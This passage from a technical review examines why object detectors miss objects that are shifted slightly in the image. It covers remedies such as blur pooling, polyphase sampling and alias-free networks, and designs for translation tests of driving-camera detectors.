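The mechanism also gives little reason to expect the same bias in detectors. In the CLIP versions they examined, the loss arises when the network condenses the whole image into one vector. Each patch's features still contain information about the off-centre object, and detectors work from such local features. None of the open-vocabulary detectors that Mütze and colleagues tested uses CLIP's image encoder (YOLO-World uses its text encoder), so CLIP's bias cannot explain their blind spots. The CLIP researchers used Grounding DINO to draw red boxes around objects, which raised CLIP's accuracy on off-centre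 objects by 7.7 points on average. A detector built on CLIP's image encoder could still have a centre bias, but its boxes would need testing to find out.

### What else changes when an object moves

A detector may miss an object at a new position for reasons other than the position itself. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) treats an object as out of context if its location, size or surrounding objects are unreasonable. Editing adds a fourth problem, because pasting the object leaves traces in the image.

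Pasting usually leaves a visible edge. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) found that such edges harm detectors trained on composites, and that training on the same scene with several kinds of blending raised AP by 8 points. A tester can likewise blend each composite in several ways and count only the misses that occur in all of them. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared five degrees of blending and found the same overall pattern, but only for background swaps, not for moved objects.

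Artefacts can also make an object easier to find. When Mütze and colleagues put plain white ovals on the road, Grounding DINO detected 175 of 179, presumably because of their sharp edges. It detected none of 21 patches where the generator had drawn only background, so the generator's seams alone did not trigger a detection. These checks make it less likely that editing caused the misses, though 21 patches is a small sample.

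A more direct control is to edit the object without moving it. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) used a generator to replace 372 objects in driving scenes with new versions of the same objects. A detector that combines camera and laser data gave the new versions slightly lower scores, and its boxes for the unedited objects barely changed. A similar drop in score after moving an object would not be evidence of shift sensitivity, because the editing alone could cause it.

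Keeping an object's pixel size fixed is a problem mainly for vertical moves. On a flat road seen by a level camera, an object's height in pixels divided by the distance from its base to the horizon equals its real height divided by the camera's height. If the camera is 1.3 metres above the road, an object 130 pixels tall with its base 130 pixels below the horizon is 1.3 metres tall. With its base 65 pixels below the horizon, it would have to be 2.6 metres tall, and at 260 pixels only 0.65 metres. The fixed boxes of Mütze and colleagues therefore imply huge objects far away and small ones nearby. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.741 between an object's area and its depth in KITTI's road images, so these objects would be unusual for a detector trained on such data.

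*Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) avoids this by first choosing a distance of up to 60 metres, then calculating the object's size and position from it. But smaller objects are harder to detect at any position. In ContextShift, shrinking objects in place increased misses by 106% on average, so a tester who rescales an object has to compare the result with objects of the same size elsewhere. Moving an object sideways on a flat road requires no rescaling.

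In at least one case, a detector lost objects more often where they blended in than where they looked out of place. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a seal detector tested on 44 seals, each pasted into 15 new environments. It lost the seal in 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). Beaches, rocks and winter scenes accounted for 29 of these losses, sometimes because sand, rock or snow hid the seal's features, while offices and city streets caused almost none.

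Detectors of many classes seem to depend more on context. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the objects in COCO photographs by how often their class occurs in that type of scene. AP50 was 23 to 35% lower for the fifth of objects whose class was rarest in its scene type than for the middle fifth. The photographs were unedited, so pasting can't explain the drop, but objects in unusual scenes may also be smaller or more hidden. It is hard to move an object without changing its context, because even a plausible new spot on the same pavement has a different background. A tester can only keep the surroundings similar and check whether misses depend on the background or the position.

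### Why a mild average can hide one-pixel failures

ContextShift's relative AP of 0.94 after moves of up to 40% of the picture is not directly comparable with the swings of 5 to 8 points that Manfredi and Wang found for moves of a single pixel. Their ΔAP picks the best and worst position for each picture, while ContextShift compares averages, and its baseline is just one position for each object.

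The imaginary detector from earlier finds 100 of 1,000 people at only about half of the positions. If everyone moves to a new place, its recall is still about 0.85, so its relative score is 1.00. But about 50 people switch between found and missed, and the gap of 8.8 points between the best and worst positions remains. YOLO26M's relative AP of 1.02 is therefore not evidence that it is stable under small shifts.

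ContextShift was also unlikely to detect such instability. It tested four distances, the shortest being 32 pixels in an image 640 pixels wide. Relative AP is the area under the curve of AP50 against distance, so the two longest moves make up 71% of it and the shortest 7%.

The four horizontal moves in such a picture are 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels, all multiples of 32. If a detector receives the picture at that width and has a coarsest stride of 32, the object keeps the same alignment with the grid after every move. This may partly explain why YOLO26M barely reacted. The vertical moves in a picture 480 pixels high are 24, 48, 96 and 192 pixels, and only the last two are multiples of 32.

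Moving an object a long way mainly measures how much new surroundings and editing hurt detection. Shifting the whole image by one pixel adds neither, so it mainly measures the effect of the object's alignment with the grid. A tester can separate these effects by pasting the object at a new spot and then shifting the finished composite by 0 to 31 pixels in each direction. If the detector misses the object at every offset, the cause is probably the spot or the edit. If it misses the object at only some offsets, the cause is the alignment.

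## Changing the detector to reduce shift sensitivity

If a detector loses objects because they align badly with its grid, a network with less aliasing should lose fewer of them. Each remedy therefore also tests a possible cause of shift sensitivity. If a remedy reduces the sensitivity, the cause it targets probably mattered, but if it doesn't, the cause may be unimportant or the remedy too weak.

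### Blurring before downsampling

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* proposes blur pooling, which adds a blur between the two steps of max pooling, taking the maximum and skipping positions. In the earlier example, the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 pooled to 0 1 0 1, and the same row moved by one place pooled to 1 1 1 1. With blur pooling, the maxima for the original row are 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. Each maximum is averaged with its neighbours, using the weights 1 2 1, and then every second result is kept. The original row now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 and the moved row gives 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75. These outputs differ by 0.25 per cell instead of up to 1, and their totals are equal.

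A convolution with a stride of two needs a similar change. The network computes the convolution at every position, applies the activation function, blurs the result and then skips positions. This quadruples the computation in that layer, so the original recipe omits the blur for ResNet's first strided convolution, where the map is largest, and some aliasing remains.

Manfredi and Wang retrained RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with a 3 × 3 blur in the backbone and repeated their one-pixel test on COCO:

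| Detector | mAP | Best minus worst mAP | Worst and best AP50 | ΔAP50 as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 2.2 | 53.9 and 59.0 | 5.1 |
| RetinaNet with blur | 35.2 | 1.4 | 51.4 and 58.6 | 3.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 2.9 | 55.7 and 62.1 | 6.4 |
| Faster R-CNN with blur | 37.8 | 2.0 | 56.3 and 60.9 | 4.6 |

They report an improvement of about 30% for both detectors. However, the row for RetinaNet with blur contains a mistake, since it gives the difference between 51.4 and 58.6 as 3.4 when it is 7.2. A gap of 7.2 would mean that blurring made RetinaNet more sensitive. The error is probably in the two scores and not in the difference, because one wrong digit and one swapped pair of digits would turn 53.4 and 56.8, which are 3.4 apart, into the printed values, and the gap in mAP also narrowed. This is still a guess, so the Faster R-CNN result is the safer evidence.

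In Faster R-CNN, blurring shrank the gap between best-case and worst-case AP50 by 1.8 points, but the worst case improved by only 0.6 points and the best case fell by 1.2. Blurring made the detector more predictable but recovered few of the objects it had been missing at bad positions.

Blurring lowered RetinaNet's mAP by 1.3 points and left Faster R-CNN's about the same. The loss may not come from the blur alone, because Manfredi and Wang trained the blurred detectors themselves but downloaded the unblurred ones. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), the same kind of fixed blur raised Mask R-CNN's box mAP from 40.1 to 40.9.

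Zou and colleagues argue that using one blur for the whole feature map works poorly, because a fine-grained background needs strong blurring to avoid aliasing, but blurring that strong smears object outlines. Their layer therefore predicts a separate blur for each location and each group of channels. It raised Mask R-CNN's box mAP further, to 41.4.

They also measured consistency by taking two random 736 × 736 crops of an 800 × 800 image and comparing detections in the overlap. A detection counts as consistent if its best match in the other crop has an IoU above 0.9. Box consistency was 65.1% without blurring, 68.8% with the fixed blur and 69.8% with the predicted blur, so about 30% of detections still had no close match even with the predicted blur. The threshold is strict for small objects, since a one-pixel error on a box 10 pixels wide fails it.

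The text detector CRAFT improved less. Glitzner and colleagues either blurred before each strided convolution or replaced the stride with average pooling:

| Downsampling | Gap, ICDAR 2013 | Gap, ICDAR 2015 | Score, ICDAR 2013 | Score, ICDAR 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 12.91 | 21.69 | 81.88 | 72.24 |
| 5 × 5 blur | 11.62 | 18.22 | 82.07 | 73.17 |
| Average pooling | 11.77 | 17.61 | 82.01 | 73.58 |

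Blurring reduced the gap between best and worst scores by 9 to 19% and slightly raised the ordinary score. In an artificial test with a white × on black, average pooling had removed most of the dependence on position. But the networks for real text had also trained on shifted, rotated and rescaled pictures, so the unblurred version had probably already learned some of the stability that blurring provides.

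Aliasing in the backbone therefore causes part of the sensitivity, but these experiments cannot show how much. Blurring reduces aliasing without eliminating it, and Manfredi and Wang did not blur the layers after the backbone. Some of the remaining gap may also be unrelated to position, because ΔAP includes any variation between versions of a picture.

An audit of each layer could locate the remaining shift sensitivity. *S3E-Det* (2026), a detector for images with many colour bands, includes such an audit for 90° rotations. For each layer, it computes the difference between the features of the rotated image and the rotated features of the original, ignoring areas without valid data, and divides this difference by the magnitude of the features. The same calculation with shifts would show whether a detector loses most of its equivariance in the backbone, in the layers that combine feature maps,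 or in the head.

### Finer grids and aerial images

Manfredi and Wang retrained CenterNet with the finer output grid described earlier. ΔAP50 fell only from 8.1 to 7.6, which could be chance variation from retraining, and the gap in mAP fell from 3.4 to 3.3. mAP itself fell from 34.6 to 33.4. The finer grid has 16 times as many cells, nearly all of them background, which makes training harder.

Detectors also kept most of their shift sensitivity on the aerial images described earlier, which have no photographer's bias. For Faster R-CNN, changing the dataset narrowed the gap in AP50 by only 0.6 points, while blurring narrowed it by 1.8.

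### Merging detections from several shifts

A developer can also leave the network alone and run it several times. Manfredi and Wang ran each detector on all four versions of a picture shifted by at most one pixel, moved the boxes back and merged them with non-maximum suppression:

| Detector | mAP, unshifted | mAP, four shifts merged | mAP, best shift for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 36.5 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
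| Faster R-CNN | 37.6 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| CenterNet | 34.6 | 35.6 | 36.3 |

CenterNet, the most shift-sensitive of the three detectors, gained the most from merging, including 2.2 points of AP50. Merging recovered more than half of the difference between CenterNet's ordinary and best mAP, but only a fifth of the difference for RetinaNet. Suppression keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so a detection that appears in only one version of the image usually remains after merging, whether it is a real person or a false alarm.

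The merged detector takes four times as long to run, which matters on a car's computer. Manfredi and Wang did not test whether its output is less sensitive to shifts, but it should be, because when the image moves one pixel to the right, two of the four new versions match two of the old ones, except at the border.

Exact equivariance would take many more runs. For a detector with a coarsest stride of 32, merging all 1,024 alignments would give the same boxes after any whole-pixel shift, except near the edges, because a shift of 32 pixels only moves every feature by one cell. Removing the strides from the network has a similar effect and takes a similar amount of computation, since a map with a stride of 32 would then need 1,024 times as many cells.

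### Choosing the sampling grid by content

A layer with a stride of two can keep the values at either even or odd positions, and ordinary networks always keep the same set. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) proposed adaptive polyphase sampling in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. With this method, the layer computes the sum of squares for each possible grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum.

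For example, consider the row 1 5 2 0 3 1, with wraparound. The values at even positions (counting from zero) are 1 2 3, with a sum of squares of 14, and those at odd positions are 5 0 1, with a sum of squares of 26. The layer keeps 5 0 1 because its sum is larger. If the row moves one place to the right, it becomes 1 1 5 2 0 3, and the layer keeps the values at even positions, 1 5 0, whose sum of squares is 26. The output is the same three values, moved by one cell. An ordinary layer, which always keeps the even positions, would return 1 2 3 before the shift and 1 5 0 after it.

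Blurring only makes the values similar, but here they are identical, so every later activation function gives the same outputs for them. A classifier built this way predicted the same label after every circular shift, even before training. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) trains a small component to choose the grid instead of using the sum of squares.

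A detector has to convert cells back into pixels, so the network must also store which grid each layer chose and use it to correct the coordinates. In the example, the value 5 moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2, and its cell moves from 0 to 1. A head that only multiplied the cell number by the stride would move the box by two pixels when the object had moved by one. Without the correction, the error after five such layers could reach 31 pixels.

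The same difficulty arises wherever a network upsamples its feature maps, as RetinaNet does to find small objects. Chaman and Dokmanić (2021), in *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling*, show that choosing the sampling grid during downsampling is not enough to make such networks shift-equivariant. Their upsampling layer puts each value back at the position it came from. They tested it on the reconstruction of medical scans.

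*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) takes a more extreme approach. Its layer describes each feature map relative to the map's maximum, so the description is the same wherever the content lies. This gave 100% consistency under circular shifts on three datasets of small images. However, the description loses the position, which a detector needs and would have to store separately.

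A weakness that matters more for road scenes is that adaptive sampling chooses one grid for the whole map, so a change in one place can affect the features everywhere else. If the 3 in the row above becomes a 6, perhaps because a bright van has driven into view, the layer picks the even positions, which score 41 against 26, and returns 1 2 6. The 5 vanishes although nothing near it has changed. Circularly shifting the whole image never triggers this fault, but moving an object could. Even in classification, Chaman and Dokmanić got perfect consistency only with circular shifts and circular padding. With ordinary padding and shifted crops, consistency was imperfect but still better than with blurring.

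Transformers can choose their patches by the same principle, as Ding and colleagues and *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) do. The latter also redesigns windowed attention and the position encodings. Its tests cover classification and semantic segmentation, but not detection.

### Alias-free networks

Adaptive sampling does not guarantee equivariance to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Alias-free networks aim to handle these shifts too, by treating each feature map as samples of a smooth continuous signal and removing any detail too fine for the grid to represent.

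Michaeli and Soudry rebuilt the transformer XCiT in this way. Before each reduction in resolution, the network removes detail too fine for the coarser grid. Activation functions create new fine detail, so the network enlarges the map, applies the function, filters the result and shrinks it again. Layer normalisation uses one standard deviation for the whole map. XCiT's attention needs no change because it compares channels instead of tokens. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. A shift only reorders the products, so their sum stays the same.

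The table gives results for the smallest version on ImageNet. The last column is accuracy under the most harmful shift in steps of half a pixel, up to three pixels in each direction:

| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 52.9 |
| With adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 62.9 |
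| Alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.5 |

All these shifts are circular. With shifted crops and with bilinear interpolation, which are closer to what a camera produces, the larger alias-free version still beat the other transformers tested. However, training it took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 for the original and 98 with adaptive sampling.

These are classification results, and there appears to be no published detection test of a polyphase or alias-free backbone. The closest work is *UNet-AF* (2026), an alias-free network for restoring damaged images, a task that, like detection, requires correctly positioned output.

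An alias-free backbone would probably help a detector, but it wouldn't make the final boxes equivariant. In the earlier example of a blurred feature, the cell values were 0 4 4 0 or 1 6 1 0, depending on the alignment, so a detector that reports an object wherever a cell exceeds 5 finds it only in the second case. The smooth signal behind the cells shifts correctly, but its peak lies between two cells in the first case and on a cell in the second. The designer would also have to estimate the height of the peak between cells before applying the threshold.

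### Giving border objects more weight

None of these methods addresses the weakness near the border. Symmetric padding, described earlier, removed a blind spot in one detector, but the padding remained uneven at the right and bottom edges. *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025) describes a possible fix, although its goal is equivariance to quarter turns. Before each layer with a stride of two, an extra convolution trims a map of width 2n to 2n − 1. The strided layer then uses the padding on both sides and still returns n values, so the padding is even for any image size. Whether this removes blind spots is untested.

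Another approach changes the training. Spatial equilibrium learning, from the researchers behind *Zone Evaluation*, gives objects near the border a stronger influence on the network. It uses a weight that is 0 at the centre of the picture and rises to 1 at the edge:

α(x, y) = 2 × max(|x − W/2| / W, |y − H/2| / H),

where W and H are the picture's width and height. In one version, an anchor counts as a positive example if its IoU with the object is at least t − γα instead of t. With t = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, an anchor at the centre needs an IoU of 0.5, while one at the edge needs only 0.3, so border objects get more positive examples. The other version multiplies the training loss by 1 + γα. The first version changed GFocal's scores as follows:

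| Test set | AP | Outermost ring | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 52.2 → 52.8 | 34.3 → 37.6 | 56.1 → 55.4 | 53.6 → 37.7 |
| COCO | 40.1 → 40.3 | 31.1 → 31.2 | 43.8 → 42.9 | 16.9 → 14.4 |
| Fruit | 76.6 → 77.0 | 60.8 → 65.7 | 83.8 → 82.7 | 56.2 → 33.6 |
| Face masks | 71.3 → 71.6 | 60.4 → 60.6 | 70.9 → 69.8 | 13.1 → 12.1 |
| Safety helmets | 49.7 → 49.9 | 45.9 → 45.9 | 47.8 → 47.9 | 3.0 → 3.1 |

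On PASCAL VOC and the fruit pictures, the border gained 3 to 5 points and the centre lost about one. On COCO, the variance fell mainly because the centre got worse, and the border gained only 0.1 points. COCO has seven times as many training pictures as VOC, so its border objects may already have had enough influence.

In their earlier paper, Zheng and colleagues also lowered the IoU requirement by the same amount everywhere. This raised AP on VOC from 51.9 to 52.5, exactly as the position weight did, so the small rise in AP does not come from the weighting by position. In the outermost ring, the uniform change lowered the score from 31.5 to 31.1, while the position weight raised it to 33.9. Extra positive examples therefore help in general, but they help the border only if they go to border objects.

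The method hardly affects DINO, a DETR-type detector. The version that changes the loss raised DINO's score in the outermost ring from 47.1 to 47.4. *Zone Evaluation* suggests the effect is small because such detectors assign only one prediction to each object during training, which leaves few positive examples to reweight.

More training signal at the border can thus raise the score there, which supports the idea that part of the zone gap comes from training. But the outermost ring on VOC still scores almost 18 points below the centre, and nobody appears to have measured the ΔAP of a detector trained this way. The method has no obvious effect on grid alignment, so a developer might need blurring as well. Random offsets during training, which evened out the position maps of Faster R-CNN, also expose the network to more unusual positions.

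### When position is useful information

A reasonable objection to reducing shift sensitivity is that an object's position in the frame helps to identify it. Manfredi and Wang even suggest exploiting a detector's lack of equivariance instead of removing it. A detector that ignored position would have to tell a distant aeroplane from a bird using only their appearance and the surrounding sky.

An object's place in the frame can help a detector identify it, but its alignment with the grid does not. Whether a pedestrian's centre falls at column 320 or 321 carries no information about whether it is a pedestrian. The sensitivity that blurring and alias-free layers reduce is therefore mostly useless variation. Consistent with this, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and the text detector all kept or improved their ordinary scores.

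Removing information about position in the frame can lower accuracy, but the evidence is mixed. Using padding that treats all positions alike in GFocal's head lowered its AP on COCO from 40.1 to 38.6. Some of that loss may come from removing the position cue and some from other effects of the wider padding. But Michaeli and Soudry found that removing the positional encodings from XCiT-Nano raised its accuracy slightly, from 70.4 to 70.7. That network also contains convolutions, which already convey the relative positions of patches.

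How much equivariance a detector should have depends on how the images are taken. In aerial photographs, microscope slides or pictures of parts on a conveyor belt, an object can lie anywhere and its position gives little information about its class, so full equivariance is desirable. But with a fixed camera above a road junction, cars appear in the same lanes every day, and a detector that exploits this may well be better as long as the camera stays in place.

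A car's camera is an intermediate case. Pedestrians can step out from either side, so there is little reason to accept results that change with sideways shifts. Height in the frame is a useful cue, but only while the camera keeps its angle. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the car's nose dips by one degree under braking, the whole scene moves by about 17 pixels. The detector should still find the same objects after a vertical shift of that size, which is more than half of a 32-pixel grid cell.

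A detector that relies on position also makes an unwelcome trade between errors, raising fewer false alarms where pedestrians seldom appear but missing the few who do appear there, such as a person climbing down an embankment. Training on objects pasted in random places, mentioned earlier, would have the opposite effect. A developer could instead make the detector as equivariant as possible and have a later program use an estimate of the horizon to judge whether each detection is plausible. This would separate the evidence from appearance and position, so the developer could test the position rule on its own and relax it on a hill.

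## What a translation test for driving would have to cover

A shift test for a car's detector should include the shifts that will occur in the car's camera images. Unedited road video contains them, because each frame shows nearly the same scene as the one before, slightly displaced.

The size of these shifts depends on the geometry of the camera. The examples below all use a camera that takes 30 frames a second at 1920 × 1080 pixels. Its focal length is 1,000 pixels, it sits 1.3 metres above the road, and the horizon runs through the middle row. If the car drives at 50 km/h and a pedestrian stands 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, the pedestrian's image moves 1.6 pixels outwards and grows 0.9 pixels taller from one frame to the next. If the car also turns at 10 degrees a second, the whole picture moves about 6 more pixels per frame.

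### Flickering detections

*ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) calls it detector flicker when a detector finds an object confidently in one frame and misses it in the next, although the object is still visible. The program described in the paper fills short gaps with a predicted box. On 200 dashcam clips with about 40,000 labelled frames, this raised AP50 to 0.617, from at most 0.578 for the versions without gap-filling. Flicker was therefore common enough to lower the AP50 of a current detector, YOLO26x, by about four points.

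Results for traffic signs are similar. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested three recognition systems on still images and then on the videos the images came from. AP50, averaged over classes, fell from 90.0 to 60.5 for one system, from 90.8 to 70.5 for another and from 94.5 to 65.7 for the third. The system that scored highest on still images came second on video. Mishra and colleagues also define a flip rate, the share of consecutive observations of the same sign in which the label changes.

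The drop of 20 to 30 points does not measure shift sensitivity. The still-image dataset excluded frames with severe glare or motion blur, while the video test kept them. Signs also pass behind other vehicles, headlights change the exposure, and many cameras read out the picture row by row, which distorts it when the car moves. Taherin and colleagues attribute flicker to partial occlusion, lighting, blur and changes of scale, and do not examine how the object aligns with the network's grid.

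To separate these causes, a tester can take the last frame in which the detector found the object, shift a copy of it by the distance the object moved before the detector lost it, and run the detector on the copy. If the detector misses the object there too, the shift alone was enough to cause the miss. If it finds the object, the tester can enlarge or blur the copy by the observed amount and try again.

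### Measuring stability along a track

Average precision cannot describe flicker because it ignores the order of frames. Zhang and Wang (2016), in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, proposed three measures that follow each object through the video. The fragment error counts how often the object switches between found and missed, and divides by the number of switches possible:

fragment error = average over all tracks of (status changes / (frames − 1)).

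Two switches in a track of 11 frames give 2/10 = 0.2. The table compares five such tracks. Its last column is the longest run of misses divided by the track length. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with event cameras, calls this the max interruption interval.

| Track of 11 frames | Recall | Fragment error | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in every frame | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
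| One miss in the middle | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Five misses in a row in the middle | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Found in every other frame | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Never found | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Recall is the same for five misses in a row as for five misses alternating with hits, but only the run of five leaves the car without any detection for a sixth of a second. Fragment error is the same for one miss as for five in a row. For braking, the longest run of misses is the most useful of the three columns.

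The centre position error measures how much a box's position varies relative to its object. For each frame, Zhang and Wang take the horizontal distance between the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes and divide it by the labelled box's width, then do the same vertically with the height. The error is the standard deviation of these values along the track, summed over both directions and averaged over tracks. For a person 40 pixels wide, a box that is always 5 pixels too far left has an error of 0, while one that alternates between 5 pixels left and 5 pixels right has an error of 5/40 = 0.125, although its IoU never changes. This matches the definition of equivariance, which allows a constant offset but not a changing one. A similar measure, the scale and ratio error, covers changes in the box's size and shape.

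Wobble in a box distorts the time to collision, which driver-assistance systems estimate from how fast the box grows. If the box around the car ahead grows from 40 to 44 pixels in 0.4 seconds, and the closing speed stays the same, the collision is 0.4 / (44/40 − 1) = 4 seconds away. If the second box is one pixel too small or too large, the estimate becomes 5.3 or 3.2 seconds.

Zhang and Wang found that stability correlated only weakly with accuracy, so a gain in mAP may not make boxes steadier. They improved both by averaging overlapping boxes, weighted by confidence, instead of keeping only the most confident one. This helped an older detector and Faster R-CNN, on street videos and on KITTI.

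Their measures need labelled tracks, which a car maker has for only a small part of its recordings. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposes measures that need no labels. The method links the detector's boxes into tracks, counts short tracks and gaps, and measures jitter by splitting each box's movement into slow and fast components. It assumes that objects move smoothly in the picture. On a rough road the camera shakes, so even a perfect detector's boxes would have fast movements, which would be counted as jitter. The method also misses any object that the detector never finds, because that object has no track.

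### Translation as a metamorphic relation

Shift tests can use unlabelled recordings for the same reason that a programmer can test a sine function without a table of sines. The programmer can check whether the program obeys the rule sin(−x) = −sin(x), an example from *DeepRoad* (2018), which tests steering networks in different weather. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *MarMot* (2023) divides it into an input relation and an output relation. For translation, the input relation is the shift of the picture, and the output relation is the equivariance condition. *HOMRS* (2021) lists translation among the simple relations available for object detection.

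*MarMot* also notes that a program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong, like the detector that never returns a box. A translation test for driving therefore needs labelled scenes to find consistent misses, but can use large amounts of unlabelled video to find inconsistent ones.

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) were among the first to apply metamorphic relations to driving. Their program DeepTest altered road pictures and checked three networks that predict a steering angle from a picture. Translation, one of seven simple alterations, moved each picture 10 to 100 pixels, equally far horizontally and vertically. They counted a violation when the squared steering error exceeded five times the network's average squared error on the original pictures. Translation produced 21 violations in one network, 35 in another and none in the third.

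These numbers depend heavily on the tolerance. For all simple alterations together, a factor of 2 gave 6,778 violations, a factor of 5 gave 330 and a factor of 9 gave 12. Tian and colleagues checked the 330 by hand and judged 27 safe. One of their examples of a false alarm is a picture moved by 50 pixels in each direction. The relation is doubtful for large shifts, because a road that appears further to the left may require different steering.

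When an image shifts, a detector's boxes should shift by exactly the same amount and its confidence scores should not change. The tolerance therefore only has to cover rounding and interpolation, and the tester can set it in pixels and confidence before the test. DeepTest's ten offsets would still be a poor sample for a detector. If the detector's coarsest stride is 32 pixels, they cover ten of the 1,024 possible alignments, all at even pixel offsets.

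Later metamorphic relations for driving mostly concern the behaviour of the whole car. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), the car should slow down when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) generates road images with different weather, perspectives and scales, and one of its relations narrows the lane without changing the lane's direction. Such tests may show that a car reacted wrongly to a pedestrian, but they do not map the positions where its detector would have missed the pedestrian.

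### Which positions, sizes and edges

Geometry gives a reason not to treat all positions alike. If the car and a pedestrian both move in straight lines at constant speed and are about to collide, the pedestrian stays at the same column of the picture and only gets larger. Sailors use the same rule, that a ship on a constant bearing is on a collision course. For a road user who crosses at a right angle, the distance from the middle column is the focal length times the road user's speed divided by the car's:

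| Road user on a collision course | Speed of the car | Distance from the middle column |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | 50 km/h | 108 pixels |
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | 10 km/h | 540 pixels |
| Cyclist at 5 m/s | 20 km/h | 900 pixels |
| Car at 48 km/h | 50 km/h | 960 pixels (edge of the frame) |

At 50 km/h, the image columns that matter most for pedestrians are near the middle, where detectors usually do best. Near a junction, the car also has to detect people and vehicles close to the edge. A person who stays in one column also stays in any vertical strip where the detector is weak. The test should therefore cover enough columns to find such strips, with objects at several sizes in each column.

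**Pedestrians at the side edge.** When a car waits at a junction or turns, people enter the image from the side. A person half a metre wide, five metres ahead of a stationary car, spans 100 pixels and enters at 10 pixels per frame, so they are partly cut off for ten frames. A test should place pedestrians at the border with different shares of the body visible, such as a tenth, a quarter, half and three quarters, and score the boxes against the visible part. Padding affects this region most, and the tests that kept objects clear of the border did not cover it.

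**Traffic lights near the top edge.** A traffic light one metre tall, with its centre 5 metres above the road, appears 20 pixels tall and 74 pixels above the horizon at a distance of 50 metres. At 10 metres it is 100 pixels tall and 370 pixels above the horizon, and at about 7 metres its centre leaves the frame. The test should follow this path in fine steps, because a slight vertical shift can move the light into a blind band like the one described earlier.

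The test would have to cover vehicles cutting in at a lower corner of the frame. Suppose a car overtakes with its near side 2.6 metres from the camera's line of travel. Its front corner enters the picture when it is 2.7 metres ahead, and its front wheel then meets the road 60 pixels above the bottom of the frame. The image shows a wheel and part of a wing, very large and cut off by one or two edges of the frame. Few test photographs show vehicles this way, so the tester will probably have to generate these cases or take them from overtaking in recorded drives.

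The test would have to include small, distant objects, because they are the most likely to disappear after a small shift. At 100 km/h, a car needs about 83 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and braking at 7 m/s². A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at that distance is 20 pixels tall and 6 wide, or about 7 × 2 pixels if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels across.

Some developers avoid shrinking a large picture by cutting it into tiles and running the detector on each, which creates new edges inside the picture. *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on photographs of circuit boards. The detector found about 26 to 63% of defects whose centres lay within 16 pixels of a tile border, and about 70 to 100% when the tiles overlapped by 128 pixels. The overlap required about 35% more tiles. These figures may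 not carry over to streets, but a tile border can cut through a pedestrian in the same way. A test of a detector that uses tiles therefore needs positions along every inner border.

The test has to run separately for each class where a missed detection could hurt someone. The dashcam clips from Taherin and colleagues have labels for seven of these classes: car, truck, bus, pedestrian, rider, bicycle and motorcycle. The test also has to cover traffic lights and signs, and it needs separate results for children and people in wheelchairs, because an average over all pedestrians could hide failures to detect them.

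The image positions a test must cover depend on how the camera is mounted. The feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 65 pixels below the horizon for a camera at 1.3 metres, and 125 pixels below it for a camera at 2.5 metres in a lorry. Braking tilts the camera briefly, while a heavy load in the boot tilts it for the whole journey. A developer who sells one detector for several vehicles has to repeat the test for each mounting, with a few degrees of tilt either way.

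### A budget for one scene

A frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels has 2,073,600 whole-pixel positions. At 5 milliseconds per run, testing one object in one scene at all of them would take almost three hours. Combining a coarse grid with fine offsets reduces this to about three minutes. The coarse grid has 32 columns and 18 rows, spaced 60 pixels apart, which gives 576 positions across the frame. Testing 8 × 8 fine offsets at each position covers different alignments with the network's grid and brings the total to 576 × 64 = 36,864 runs.

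The tester moves the object within its scene to set its coarse position, then shifts the finished composite to set the fine offset. As described earlier, this separates the effect of the object's place in the scene from the effect of its alignment.

With a stride of 32, eight fine offsets in steps of 4 pixels would reach only 64 of the 1,024 alignments. Because 60 is also a multiple of 4, every run would have an alignment that is a multiple of 4 in both directions. Steps of 5 pixels reach all 1,024 without extra runs. Every alignment then occurs at least 32 times, each time at a different place in the frame.

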